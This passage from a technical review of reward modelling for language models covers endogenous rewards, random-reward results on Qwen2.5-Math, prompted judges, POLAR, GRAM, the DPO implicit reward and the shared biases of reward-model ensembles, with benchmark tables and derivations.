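With α at 1 and the KL weight β at 0.01, the value Li and colleagues used in their experiment, the exponent is 101. A response that was 10% more likely than another at the start ends up about 15,000 times as likely. Training therefore makes the model give its most probable responses almost every time. Whether this helps or does harm depends on whether those responses are usually right. Li and colleagues warn that the method could reinforce a model's biases, and that a second round, using the trained policy's own reward, would bring no further gain.

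### Mathematics, and the problem of random rewards

To test self-improvement, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on competition problems, using rewards from a frozen copy of the model. Average accuracy on five tests rose from 33.0 to 38.8. The largest gain was on Minerva (12.1 to 22.8) and the smallest on AIME 2024 (19.0 to 20.4).

The gain probably didn't come from rewarding correct answers. In this experiment, each token's weight was 0.95 times that of the token before it, with no floor, so the first 60 tokens carried about 95% of the total weight. In a 300-token solution, the final token had less than a millionth of the first token's weight. Part of the gain may come from tidier output, because in the paper's sample solution the original model drifts into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one answers clearly.

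Qwen2.5-Math is also a poor model for this test, because it can improve under rewards that contain no information. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments from 2025 in which random rewards raised the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter version on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The endogenous reward raised it by 4.4 points. These gains are not directly comparable because the set-ups differ, but a rise of a few points on this model is weak evidence of the reward's quality. Under random rewards, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

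Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that clipping, which limits the size of each policy update, amplifies the model's existing tendency to reason in the style of code. Another is contamination, meaning that the model saw the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. A third view is that strong models improve under random rewards regardless of model family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability. If they lower it, the effect resembles the sharpening described above.

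Training results also depend on the input. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with coin-flip rewards on strings of random tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem preceded the string.

Li and colleagues compared the trained policy only with its starting model. A convincing test would add a training run with random rewards, a second model family, and problems written after the model's training data was collected.

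### Asking a model to judge

A prompted judge also needs no new preference data. It reads a response and answers a question about it, as in the last three rows of the RM-Bench table. Li and colleagues treat the probability of "yes" as a special case of their reward, where the scored response is just the word "yes". This avoids both problems from the earlier examples, because the scored text stays the same whatever the length or wording of the judged response. But it works only if the model can express its judgement in the answer. The 1-to-10 scores did worse than guessing, probably because whole-number scores often tie.

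Newer judge models write text before they give a score. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which is designed to improve with more computation per judgement. The model writes its own principles and critiques and then, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), combines several samples by voting.

### POLAR: learning to tell policies apart

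Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, add a large stage of pretraining that needs no human labels. Their method, POLAR, trains a model to recognise whether the same policy wrote two texts:

1. Take the opening of a document and pick two language models at random from a pool of 184.
2. Have the first model write two continuations, A₁ and A₂, and the second model write one, B.
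3. Train the reward model to score A₂ above B when it sees A₁ as a reference:

loss = −log σ( r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B) ).

4. Fine-tune on 150,000 prompts, each with three responses that people have ranked. The best serves as the reference, and the model learns to score the second above the third.

During policy training, POLAR scores each response against a reference answer to the same prompt. Pretraining teaches it to measure similarity rather than quality, so the reward's accuracy depends on the quality of the reference. If the reference contains a mistake, a response that repeats the mistake may score well.

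Training the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR on 3.6 trillion tokens took 175 hours on 912 GPUs, and fine-tuning it took half an hour on 16 GPUs. Dou and colleagues stress how few labels POLAR needs. They list 40 million labels for Skywork-Reward-8B, but elsewhere in the paper they say it was trained on 80,000 pairs. The lower figure fits Skywork's published dataset, so POLAR used more labels than Skywork-Reward-8B.

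POLAR picked the better of two responses to science and technology questions 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best rival model. On creative writing, the figures were 85.5% and 57.9%. All the models received the top-ranked answer as a reference, but only POLAR had been trained with references.

The team then trained four policies with PPO. Llama 3.1 8B's score across 20 benchmarks rose from 47.4 to 56.3 with POLAR and to 49.6 with WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The next table breaks down the sources of the gain. The policy is InternLM3-8B, and the reward models have 7 billion parameters unless stated otherwise.

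| Training | Average over 20 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 56.4 |
| PPO, ranked responses only | 59.7 |
| PPO, ranked responses and references | 60.8 |
| PPO, full POLAR | 63.2 |
| PPO, WorldPM (72 billion) | 60.5 |

Pretraining adds 2.4 points and references add about 1. Even without pretraining, the small model with references slightly beat WorldPM, so part of POLAR's lead over ordinary reward models comes from the references, which those models didn't have during PPO. The models without pretraining were competitive at predicting preferences and fell behind only in policy training, so here too benchmark accuracy failed to predict the quality of the trained policy.

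Larger models should help, but slowly. Across five models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the pretraining loss fell in proportion to N^(−0.0425), where N is the number of parameters, so doubling the size cuts the loss by about 3%.

### GRAM: learning from unlabelled responses

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to take a prompt and two responses and output "A" or "B" for the better one. The model first learns to write both responses, one after the other, given only the prompt, which requires pairs of responses but no labels. It then learns to output the label.

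The second stage uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. If d is the logit of the correct letter minus that of the other, and ε is the share of probability assigned to the wrong letter, the loss is

−(1 − ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d) = −log σ(d) + εd.

This is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty for a large gap. The Bradley-Terry loss alone keeps pushing the two responses' scores apart, however large the gap is. With ε at 0.1, the value used in GRAM, the loss with the penalty is lowest at d = 2.2, where the model assigns the label a probability of 90%.

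GRAM computes a reward for a single response by comparing it with a reference response in both orders and averaging the two probabilities. The table shows accuracy for models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and trained on the same 400,000 comparisons.

| Model | Same source as training | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scoring model | 69.3% | 74.1% |
| Outputs a letter | 66.8% | 80.0% |
| Outputs a letter, label smoothing | 67.9% | 80.7% |
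| GRAM | 70.4% | 85.1% |

Label smoothing alone adds 0.7 points on RewardBench, so most of GRAM's gain over the plain letter model seems to depend on the first stage. Prompted GPT-4 scored 86.0 without this training. The ordinary scoring model does better than the letter models on familiar data and worse on new data. The HelpSteer2-Preference comparison found the opposite on RewardBench, with scoring models ahead, but it used a much larger base model and fewer than 7,000 pairs.

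GRAM helps most clearly when adapting to a new task. After fine-tuning on 3,000 labelled pairs of summaries, it reached 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on all 92,000. In another test with 5,000 labels, accuracy was 56.5% with no first stage, 67.4% when the first stage left out summaries and 74.7% when it used only summaries. It is therefore worth collecting unlabelled text from the same field as the task. A successor, *GRAM-R²* (2025), uses self-training on unlabelled data and writes out its reasoning before judging.

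### The DPO implicit reward

DPO trains a policy directly on ordinary preference pairs. Its reward comes from turning round the formula for the optimal policy. If the optimal policy π is proportional to π₀e^(r/β), then

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a constant for the prompt.

DPO puts this implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss, where the constant cancels. It trains the policy's probabilities instead of a scoring head. Dividing by π₀ removes much of the endogenous reward's bias. Before training, the one-token and 40-token replies both have a reward of zero, regardless of how common each is. ImplicitPRM's token scores and *RewardUQ*'s dropout ensemble use the same kind of ratio.

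The implicit reward often generalises worse than an explicit reward model trained on the same data. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the implicit reward's dependence on the exact words in the responses. Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 40% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 20% and "Nope" 10%, and people prefer "Yes" to "No". A small training step raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "No" by 0.1. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the log-probabilities of "Sure" and "Nope" both fall by about 0.02. The reward for "Sure" therefore falls by as much as the reward for "Nope", even though "Sure" means the same as the preferred answer.

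An explicit model scores the final hidden state instead, so if "Yes" and "Sure" lead to similar hidden states, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other. Razin and colleagues prove that, for one-token responses and a frozen network, the implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% on responses that never appeared in training, while the explicit model can rank them correctly if the hidden states reflect their meaning.

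In a simple experiment, both kinds of model were trained to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. When tested on paraphrases of those responses, the explicit models were right every time and the implicit models about 2% of the time. The next table gives average accuracy for six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on either general chat or mathematics.

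| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The third row is an exception to the general pattern. Implicit models trained on chat were ten points better at judging mathematics and code, and Razin and colleagues do not establish why.

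They reject a popular explanation for the gap, that an implicit model must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. To score correct responses higher by a margin δ, the model needs to raise their probability by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ at 1 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a correct response with an initial probability of one in a trillion is still very unlikely to be generated. When tested on finding a route that visits every point of a network once, the implicit model identified valid routes 99.3% of the time but never produced one.

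### Mixing these signals in an ensemble

No published study appears to have trained a policy against an ensemble that combines these signals with ordinary reward models. The reason to try is that, in results like Razin and colleagues', explicit models do better on chat and implicit ones do better on mathematics and code. But accuracy alone doesn't show whether two models make different mistakes. In the table's first row, the explicit models are wrong on 24.8% of pairs and the implicit ones on 35.4%. The two kinds could share none of these errors, or the implicit models could repeat every error that the explicit ones make. Counting the shared errors on held-out pairs would settle this with little compute. Weak members can also make an ensemble worse, and on tasks where a model acts over many steps, *AgentRM* (2025) found that an explicit reward model beat both an implicit one and a prompted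 judge.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on shared errors in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They had ten leading reward models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Llama gave higher scores to words about achievement and independence, while models built on Gemma gave higher scores to words about relationships. Two of the models came from the same developer and were trained on the same preference data, but the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest and the one built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest.

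Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities of the underlying language models, including versions with no instruction tuning. To measure it, they treated the log-ratio of two models' probabilities as an implicit reward. Raw log-ratios exaggerate differences on words that neither model would use. A junk token with a probability of 10⁻¹² in one model and 10⁻⁸ in the other has a log-ratio of 9.2, while a word with probabilities of 30% and 60% has one of only 0.69. Multiplying by the average of the two probabilities reduces the first to almost zero and the second to 0.31. On this measure, Llama favoured "Freedom" over "Love" relative to Gemma in all 21 pairings of model sizes. The bias also persisted when the team trained its own reward models on identical preference data.

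An explicit reward model, an implicit one and a prompted judge built on the same language model may therefore all share that model's biases, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right. Ensemble members from different model families would at least disagree about "Freedom" and "Love". This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' results with different pretraining seeds, though judges from different families shared errors in Rentschler and Roberts' work.

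The endogenous reward of the policy's own starting model is a particularly poor choice of member. Suppose it has weight w beside an ordinary reward r. The optimal policy is then proportional to

π₀^(1 + w/β) · e^(r/β),

taking α as 1. With w and β both at 0.1, this is the result of using r alone but starting from π₀², a sharpened version of the same model. The extra member provides no second opinion about quality. It only pulls the policy towards what the starting model was already most likely to write.

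The signals also need a common scale. The log-probability of a 400-token response can easily be −200, while an ordinary reward model's scores might differ by 2 or 3 points, so a plain average would depend almost entirely on the log-probability. Standardising each member's scores across several responses to the same prompt would fix this, as in the *RVPO* experiments with rubric criteria.

POLAR may be the most useful addition to an ensemble if people have checked its reference answers. A checked reference gives POLAR information that the other members lack, so it could still give a low score to a response that they all overrate.
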